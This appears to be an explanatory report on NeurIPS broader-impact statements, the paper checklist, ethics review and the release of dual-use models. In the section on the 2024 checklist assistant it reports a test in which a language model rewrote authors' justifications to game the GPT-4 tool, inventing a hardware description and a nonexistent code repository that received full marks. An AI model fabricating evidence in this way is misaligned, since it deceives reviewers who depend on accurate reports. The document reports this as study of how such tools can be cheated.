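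Lupșa (2025), in *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications*, examined 49 highly cited NeurIPS papers published since 2020. Most had a dedicated section on broader impact, even though only about 28% dated from 2020. Few of these sections mentioned the datasets used. Highly cited papers are not typical, so the results are weak evidence about the average submission.

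Authors differ in how they treat the checklist items. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answers "no" on broader impacts. The introduction covers a benefit, and the authors write, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." This is candid but gives no reason, although NeurIPS asks for one. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) answers "yes", but its justification is that mostly theoretical work raises no societal or ethical concern. A count of "yes" answers would rank the second paper above the first, although neither checklist names a harm.

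*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, names malicious steering of a model as a risk. It answers "yes" to the question on safeguards, explaining that the released files work only with other models, whose weights users must obtain separately under licence. This is a modest barrier to misuse. The paper also says that the work is not intended as a tool for attacking real robots, but that statement does nothing to prevent such use.

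### What authors said in 2020

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 people recruited through social media and research channels such as Slack and email lists. Only 37 of them (74%) had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Of these, more than 75% believed that nobody had considered the broader impact statements at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

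The confusion arose because NeurIPS had told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but had also reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably conclude that the statement did not matter, or that a frank one might get the paper flagged on ethical grounds.

The vast majority of submitters spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% wrote it without help from outside the author team. Almost half said it was not challenging. Respondents were split on whether "broader impact" was the right framing for the requirement (44% in favour, 56% against). One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another said that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped, 92% chose examples of statements.

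These percentages come from only 37 submitters, so each person accounts for nearly three percentage points. People with strong opinions are also more likely to answer a survey they come across online. The survey is good evidence that both attitudes existed, but not of how common each was among all authors, who made more than 9,000 submissions.

### The 2024 checklist assistant

In 2024 NeurIPS tried to help authors with the checklist. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. For each of the 15 questions, the tool sent GPT-4 the author's answer and justification, the official guidelines and up to 15,000 words of the paper. GPT-4 returned written feedback and a score, which was shown to authors as either "no concerns" or "needs improvement". Reviewers never saw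 the results.

The researchers recruited volunteers through a NeurIPS blog post eight days before the abstract deadline. They received 539 responses to a survey at registration and 234 submissions to the tool, including repeat versions of some papers. The tool marked at least eight questions "needs improvement" in every submission, and 12 or more in over half of them.

Even so, most of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the tool were positive about it. About 70% found it useful and 70% expected to change their paper or checklist, though enthusiasm was lower than beforehand. Of 52 comments on problems, 20 concerned inaccuracy and 14 excessive strictness. One author complained that the tool had inferred from a discussion of "interpretability" that the study involved human subjects.

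The planned changes were mostly to the checklist. Of the 35 survey responses that described specific changes, 14 mentioned better justifications and six mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Goldberg and colleagues also compared the first and second versions of 40 papers that authors had submitted more than once. Authors had rewritten at least one justification in 39 of the papers and changed at least one answer in 22, including three papers where the answer on broader impacts went from "n/a" to "yes". More than half of the rewritten justifications had at least doubled in length.

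It is unclear how much of this the tool caused. Authors normally revise their papers and fill in checklists in the days before a deadline, and there was no control group to show what these authors would have done without the tool. Volunteers for an experimental tool are also probably more conscientious, or fonder of language models, than the average author. Goldberg and colleagues call for randomised experiments. NeurIPS could, for instance, give half of the volunteers access and compare the final papers of both groups.

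The researchers also tested whether authors could cheat. They had another language model rewrite the justifications without changing the paper, and gave it three attempts to get better feedback from the tool. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The rewriting model had invented a description of computer hardware and a link to a nonexistent code repository, and the tool gave these false justifications full marks. On the Code of Ethics item, the tool's scores varied about as much across repeated assessments of the same paper as they did between papers, so a score on that item meant very little. A current model would probably catch more fabrications than GPT-4, which is now old, but authors can also use current models to write them.

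### Boilerplate or reflection

Critics say the requirement produces boilerplate, and in some cases the conferences supplied the wording. NeurIPS's advice in 2020 included the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", and Nanayakkara and colleagues found statements that repeated it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) later offered authors a ready-made statement that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

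The 2025 review *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* criticizes the NeurIPS checklist as long and tedious, and says it does not reach readers and leads researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. These criticisms are opinions, not findings of the review. The checklist does now appear in published papers, though few readers are likely to look for it.

Defenders reply that writing a statement prompts authors to think. They can point to the theorists who wrote one although they were allowed not to, and to the survey respondents who valued the exercise. They can also point to an earlier study, cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues, of influential machine learning papers written without a requirement. It found that open consideration of societal benefits or harms was extremely rare.

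The fall from about 90% to 33% in 2021 supports part of each argument. Most authors evidently wrote about impacts because they had to, so the rule produced statements that would otherwise not have been written. But one year of writing them did not create a habit that lasted once the rule was loosened.

Some of the statements are clearly boilerplate, but how many is unknown. None of these studies measured how closely the statements resembled one another, which would be the direct test. Brevity is a poor substitute. An hour is enough time to think seriously about a 138-word paragraph, and an author who concludes after careful reflection that the risks are remote may write the same dull sentence as one who has not thought about them at all.

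### Evidence about research conduct

Even a thoughtful statement may not affect the research. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that authors had most likely written their statements near the end of their projects, because the statements described the work in retrospect. In 2020 authors had little choice, since NeurIPS announced the rule when many projects were already well advanced. Later authors have known about the questions from the start, but no study has followed them through a project to see whether the questions changed their choice of data, methods or release plans.

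The five papers from 2021 in which authors had acted on a harm are the closest evidence of such an effect, but they are ambiguous. In one, the authors noted the environmental harm of training large models and offered their own faster algorithm as the remedy. A faster algorithm is publishable in its own right, so they may well have developed it without any thought of the environment.

Pressure from ethics reviewers has produced clearer changes, at least in what authors agree to do. Liu and colleagues read 96 public ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. Reviewers recommended adding material in 67% of the reviews and removing something in only 6%. Authors replied to 56 of the reviews and always accepted at least some of the suggestions that applied. One team promised to replace 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators had retracted, and said they had used it only because an earlier paper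 had. However, nearly all of these papers were accepted, so their authors had more reason than most to cooperate.

As the previous section described, authors of rejected and withdrawn ICLR papers seldom changed their methods after an ethics flag. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of later versions. Three of the 25 researchers they invited agreed to be interviewed. One called peer review "really about an editorial process", and another compared it to a "coin flip". Three interviews cannot establish what most researchers believe, but they fit the pattern in the papers. If an expert's objection seldom changes a study, a paragraph that authors write themselves at the end probably changes it even less often.

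### Hullman's proposal

Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, worked on the studies of the 2020 and 2021 statements and found many of the statements fairly vacuous. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), she proposed moving the discussion of broader impacts into the related work section. Authors would cite existing critical scholarship on technology like theirs and add their own thoughts only where they saw a gap.

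The proposal is meant to avoid several weaknesses. Authors have little incentive to criticise their own work and little training in social questions, but they know how to find and cite papers. They also know what happens if they overlook an important paper, but they have no idea how reviewers judge an impact statement. Authors often write the related work section early, when they might still be able to change their research, though Hullman was less confident about this last point.

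Priyanka Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are uniquely placed to foresee the harms of their work. Hullman accepted that authors know the technical details best, but thought it contradictory to say both that seeing the consequences takes careful reflection and that people new to the subject will describe them well.

A commenter on the post objected that compulsory citations would make boilerplate worse. The commenter argued that empty sentences only waste time, whereas compulsory citations would reward whoever wrote the first critical paper on each topic, and authors would copy the reference for years whether or not the paper was any good. This is plausible, since authors already copy citations from one another. New work may also have no critical literature to cite, so the proposal looks most useful for established technologies such as face recognition,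 where authors can draw on a large body of scholarship instead of guessing.

The same commenter suggested exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement and checking a year later whether their effects on society looked any worse. Such effects would be very hard to measure over a year, and most papers have none that anyone could detect. Hullman suggested the more practical experiment of comparing statements that authors write as part of related work with stand-alone ones, to see which are easier to write and which are better.

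## Whether a conference checklist can govern dual-use research

The case for giving this job to peer reviewers predates the NeurIPS rule. *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first published as a blog post in 2018, argued that computer scientists advertised the benefits of their work and ignored the harms. Researchers can ignore voluntary guidelines, but most academics need to publish, so reviewers have leverage over nearly all of them. The post called on reviewers to insist that authors discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and support their claims with evidence. Reviewers could start with the next paper they received and cite the post as their justification.

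Hecht and colleagues, who first made the case for considering societal impacts in peer review, did not want it to block dangerous results. Under their proposal, reviewers would reject a paper that predicted illness from people's social media posts if it ignored privacy. But a paper that discussed its harms could still be published, even if everyone agreed that it would do more harm than good. They wanted universities to consider a researcher's choice of projects in hiring and promotion instead. They were stricter about grant proposals, because nobody is entitled to public money for research that hurts the public.

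*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) argues that authors know the technical limits of their work and can often spot an application before regulators do. Early warning gives other researchers time to build defences. Requiring impact statements might also train a generation of researchers to think about consequences, and the statements could show where the field agrees about a risk.

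They were less confident than Hecht and colleagues that the rule would work. Authors might write poor statements, resent the subject, or believe that writing a paragraph was enough to address it. Readers might feel safer than they should. Company researchers might avoid naming risks that could embarrass their employer. This is a particular problem for dual-use research because companies build many of the most capable models.

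Prunkl and colleagues compared the 2020 requirement with older forms of oversight, including institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on people. "Narrow" impacts come from the research process itself, while "broad" impacts include what others may later do with the results.

| Form of oversight | Research covered | Impacts | Benefits or harms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
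| NeurIPS 2020 requirement | All but very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
| IRBs | Human subjects | Narrow | Both | Early |
| Some other computing conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Funding bodies | All | Broad | Mainly benefits | Early |

Studies have found that different IRBs reach very different decisions, even though their task is much better defined than that of NeurIPS reviewers. Clearer instructions would therefore probably not eliminate inconsistent ethics flags at NeurIPS.

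### What the Code of Ethics requires

The NeurIPS rules on dual-use research are mostly in the Code of Ethics. Its ban on weapons research applies only if the primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Dual-use research by definition has another purpose, so a drone navigation method presented as a tool for delivering parcels would pass.

Under the broader security clause, authors should consider whether applications of their work could open vulnerabilities or cause serious accidents and, if so, recommend or implement protections. The code also contains the rule on following system owners' procedures for disclosing security flaws, and a clause on controlled release that closely matches the safeguards item.

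NeurIPS can investigate violations at any time, including after the conference. Penalties include revoking a paper's publication status and informing the authors' institutions. These powers are considerable, but it is hard to prove that someone failed to consider a risk.

### An example: releasing a voice-cloning model

Suppose a team submits a paper on a model that can imitate anyone's voice from a ten-second recording, and plans to let anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The model could restore speech to people who have lost it, but it could also help criminals impersonate a victim's relatives on the phone.

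The foundational-research exemption does not cover the team's work, because the work has a direct path to fraud. Answering "N/A" on the safeguards item would also be hard to defend. But the code also encourages openness. Authors should provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and when they release a model, they should make the information needed to understand it accessible for outside scrutiny. NeurIPS lists model weights as an example of such information in both clauses.

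Making the weights downloadable is very good for openness but bad for safety. The team could add a filter that rejects famous voices and a licence that forbids fraud, but users can remove the filter and criminals will ignore the licence. The team also cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

The team has two safer options. With gated access, it would share the weights only with researchers whose identity and purpose it had checked. With hosted access, it would keep the weights on its own server, and users would send in text and a voice sample and get audio back. The team could then require proof that the speaker had consented, for instance by having them read out a random sentence, and could block abusive users.

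Either option can satisfy the openness clauses as NeurIPS words them. Weights are one of several things authors can provide for reproducibility, and the 2026 handbook adds "descriptions of the code" to the list. The team could publish its evaluation code, describe the training and let other researchers test the hosted model. Auditors who need to look inside the model could apply for the weights.

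The harder conflict is that reviewers count a "no" on reproducibility against authors, while a usage policy is enough for a "yes" on item 11. A team that wants its paper accepted may therefore prefer to post the weights with a policy attached. NeurIPS could reduce this incentive by telling reviewers to treat gated or hosted access as adequate for high-risk models.

A hosted model costs money to run, and once the team shuts it down, nobody can repeat the tests. If the team instead shares gated weights, one careless recipient can leak them. A sufficiently detailed paper would also let a skilled group train its own version, so these safeguards mainly stop people who could not have built the model themselves. That group probably includes most people who would use the model for phone fraud.

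### Timing and the Stanford alternative

One objection to governing research with a checklist is that reviewers see a paper only after the research is finished. None of the reviews that Prunkl and colleagues compare is at once early, broad and attentive to harm. Stanford University created a review that is, and *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes its first year, in which a major AI funding program withheld grants until researchers had completed the review.

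Applicants wrote a statement, usually a page or more, about the project's risks to society and how they would design it to reduce them. At least two faculty members from different fields then read each proposal that the program wanted to fund. The panel could approve the proposal, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The panel reviewed six large grants and 35 smaller ones. It asked all six teams with large grants and ten of those with smaller grants to respond to its concerns, and it eventually supported every project.

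In a survey of the smaller teams, 58% of respondents said the process had influenced their project's design. Among those the panel had asked to respond, the figure was 67%, but that was only four of six people. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers named a specific change they had made, and one of the four had changed how they handled the dual-use side of their work. Another said the panel's advice came too late because they had already collected their data.

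This is better evidence of changes to research than any available for the NeurIPS checklist, but it is still weak. The researchers reported on themselves, all of them worked with one university's program, and nobody had measured their attitudes beforehand. Some had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Stanford has kept the review going, and Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria.

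Early review can be lenient too. One team wanted to build models to analyse remote sensing data for sustainability research. It acknowledged that authoritarian states might use the models for surveillance, but argued that such states could already collect the data to train their own. The panel pointed out that naming a malicious use does not prevent it and suggested safeguards, but did not require the team to reply.

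The timing objection is strong where the harm lies in the choice of topic or data. It is much weaker for the safeguards item, because authors can still decide how to release a model when they submit the paper. By then they also know what the model can do, which a grant panel can only guess. A funding review also misses anyone who does not need the grant, including most company researchers. Funding review and conference review would work better together than either alone.

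### Preprints and public weights

The reply on timing depends on the authors not having released anything yet. Many machine learning researchers post a public version of their paper, called a preprint, before or during review, which NeurIPS allows. If they also post the model's weights, rejecting the paper cannot undo the release, and revoking an accepted paper would only take away the authors' credit.

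Anonymity rules make the problem worse. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to look for a submission's preprint, because they might learn who wrote it. A reviewer could therefore approve a careful plan for gated access without knowing that the authors had put the weights online a month earlier. NeurIPS could fix this easily by asking authors to declare on the checklist whether the model is already public, and having someone other than the reviewers verify their answer.

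Hecht and colleagues saw the difficulty with preprints in 2018 and wanted technology journalists to act as a second check by asking researchers about the downsides of their work. Some of them wanted the press to avoid preprints altogether. This might embarrass a researcher who wants publicity, but someone looking for a voice-cloning tool can find it without press coverage.

The rule can deter reckless releases before anyone submits a paper. Publication at NeurIPS is valuable, so authors who expected such a release to lead to rejection would have a reason to withhold the weights. But the threat of rejection is not very credible, because reviewers flag papers inconsistently and NeurIPS is rarely known to have rejected one on ethical grounds.

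### Whether authors and reviewers can foresee misuse

Prunkl and colleagues point out that even social scientists who specialise in predicting how people will use a general-purpose technique find it hard, and most computer scientists have no such training. They cite a British pilot that required applicants for nanoscience grants to list the risks of their work. Most wrote about lesser risks such as laboratory safety, very few mentioned environmental impacts, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they had lacked guidance.

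Hecht and colleagues reply that researchers already make predictions when they promise benefits, so they cannot claim that only harms are unpredictable. They also think many harms are easy to predict. They suggest initially requiring authors to address any relevant harm that has received significant media coverage. This is a reasonable minimum that would cover the voice-cloning case, but not a new kind of misuse that nobody has reported yet.

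Experts can spot some issues that authors miss. The Stanford panel raised at least one new issue for 26 of the 35 smaller projects. Ten of the research teams had mentioned dual use themselves, and Bernstein and colleagues counted eight proposals where panellists raised a dual-use concern that the team had not. It is not known whether these concerns were realistic, but they suggest that authors' own answers don't reliably show which papers are risky. At NeurIPS, an expert normally sees a paper only if someone without that expertise has flagged it. The conference could send every submission that releases a voice, image or language model to a specialist, but this would give ethics reviewers much more work.

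A reviewer of a single paper cannot address some consequences of research. NeurIPS noted in the description of a panel discussion that real-world effects often come from the combined progress of many papers. Ten modest improvements to speech synthesis could make fraud easy even if none of them alone would justify an objection.

### Pedro Domingos and the charge of politicisation

Domingos, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Washington, objected to the whole idea. GeekWire reported in December 2020 that he called it alarming that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews and asked how it would guard against ideological bias. His Spectator article *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020) argued that the new rules were part of a wider effort by the political left to control algorithms. He thought it absurd to make researchers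 discuss the social benefits and evils of their work when they had merely made an algorithm faster. A month later, his Quillette article *Beating Back Cancel Culture* (2021) described the rules as "ideological litmus tests" for publication.

Domingos objected mainly to a line in the 2020 call for papers that allowed NeurIPS to reject work that created or reinforced "unfair bias". People disagree about what is unfair, and he argued that removing bias from algorithms often means adding bias in favour of particular groups. He called the rule against papers whose primary purpose is harm "less controversial". His objection is therefore much stronger on fairness than on misuse, since people of all political persuasions oppose misuses such as phone fraud.

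Dual-use judgements still involve politics, though. An engineer who believes that a democracy needs better weapons to deter an invasion could reasonably see the ban on increasing lethality as a political position. Domingos does not make this argument, but it illustrates his point better than the speed of algorithms does.

Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics specialist, replied that ethical assessment has rigorous methods and that critics like Domingos lacked the skills to judge them. Her reply addresses the claim that ethics is mere opinion, but not the worry about who applies the methods. The leaders of Domingos's former department objected to his tone and to his dismissal of concerns about marginalised groups. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, considered it "absolutely essential" to think about the ethical impact of research, but found it hard to dispute what Domingos said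 about online attacks and intolerance of debate.

Domingos names no paper that NeurIPS rejected for political reasons, and the public cannot check whether it rejected any, because NeurIPS did not publish the four papers it rejected in 2020 or its reasons. Lance Fortnow had the same difficulty. NeurIPS could answer both critics by publishing anonymised summaries of such decisions, which would also show authors what it considers unacceptable. The summaries would have to omit any details that could help someone misuse the work.

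### How far the rules have spread

Domingos also complained in 2020 that NeurIPS was an outlier in requiring impact statements. But by the end of the 2021 review, Bengio and colleagues could name four other conferences in language processing, computer vision and machine learning that had taken steps to set ethical expectations.

Some venues borrowed text from the NeurIPS checklist. ACL Rolling Review's Responsible NLP Research checklist, which EMNLP 2025 authors completed, is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS version. It includes a question about potential risks, with guidance that mentions dual use and suggests gated release as one way to limit harm. As at NeurIPS, authors may answer "no" if they justify it. The 2024 guidelines of ICML, another leading machine learning conference, draw on the 2022 NeurIPS checklist and include a question about negative impacts.

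Neither ACL Rolling Review nor ICML has a separate safeguards item. ACL Rolling Review partly addresses safeguards in its guidance on intended use, which says authors should specify how they have tried to confine their data or models to safe uses. The ICML guidelines contain nothing similar. The general question about impacts did spread, but it gives authors less specific instructions about dangerous releases.

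Adoption by other conferences is also poor evidence that the rules work. The organisers of a 2022 conference developed the ACL Rolling Review checklist, so they must have borrowed the NeurIPS questions before anyone could know much about their effects. Conferences share many reviewers and organisers, and a checklist is easy to copy.

ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that accepted papers would include their authors' checklist answers, partly because authors might think harder about answers that others could see. The large share of authors who dismissed risks in that first public set is not encouraging. But authors had been filling in the checklist on the submission form since February 2024, so the organisers should have unpublished answers from before the change. They could compare the two sets to find out whether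 publicity improved the answers.

### Decisions outside the conference

Some of the most consequential decisions about dual-use results are made outside conferences. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had first told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop similar attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

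The NeurIPS checklist would have been of little use here. Researchers who wrote up the attack could answer "n/a" on safeguards, and the disclosure rule in the Code of Ethics would not help them because nobody owns the mathematics behind a widely used cipher. Submitting the paper would itself reveal the attack to several reviewers and an area chair.

In July 2026, however, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* openly described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The checklist has no question about whether an attack works on deployed systems, although this is probably the most important factor in deciding whether to publish it. Companies also limit access to models. In September, OpenAI said it would initially reserve the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of its Astra model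 for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). NeurIPS suggests the same kind of gated access, but OpenAI can enforce it because it controls the model.

Partial disclosure causes problems of its own. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by the time the companies issued their statement. Outside cryptographers cannot check findings they have not seen. The companies also settled the matter with one government, although people everywhere rely on the same cryptography.

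Secrecy may not last, either. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports this view. Withholding the methods gives people time to replace vulnerable systems, and both companies now plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

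A university researcher who made such a discovery might not know whom to tell, and would risk losing credit if others published first. NeurIPS could help by giving researchers a confidential contact who can reach security agencies, and by recording the date of a discovery so that researchers can delay publication without losing credit.
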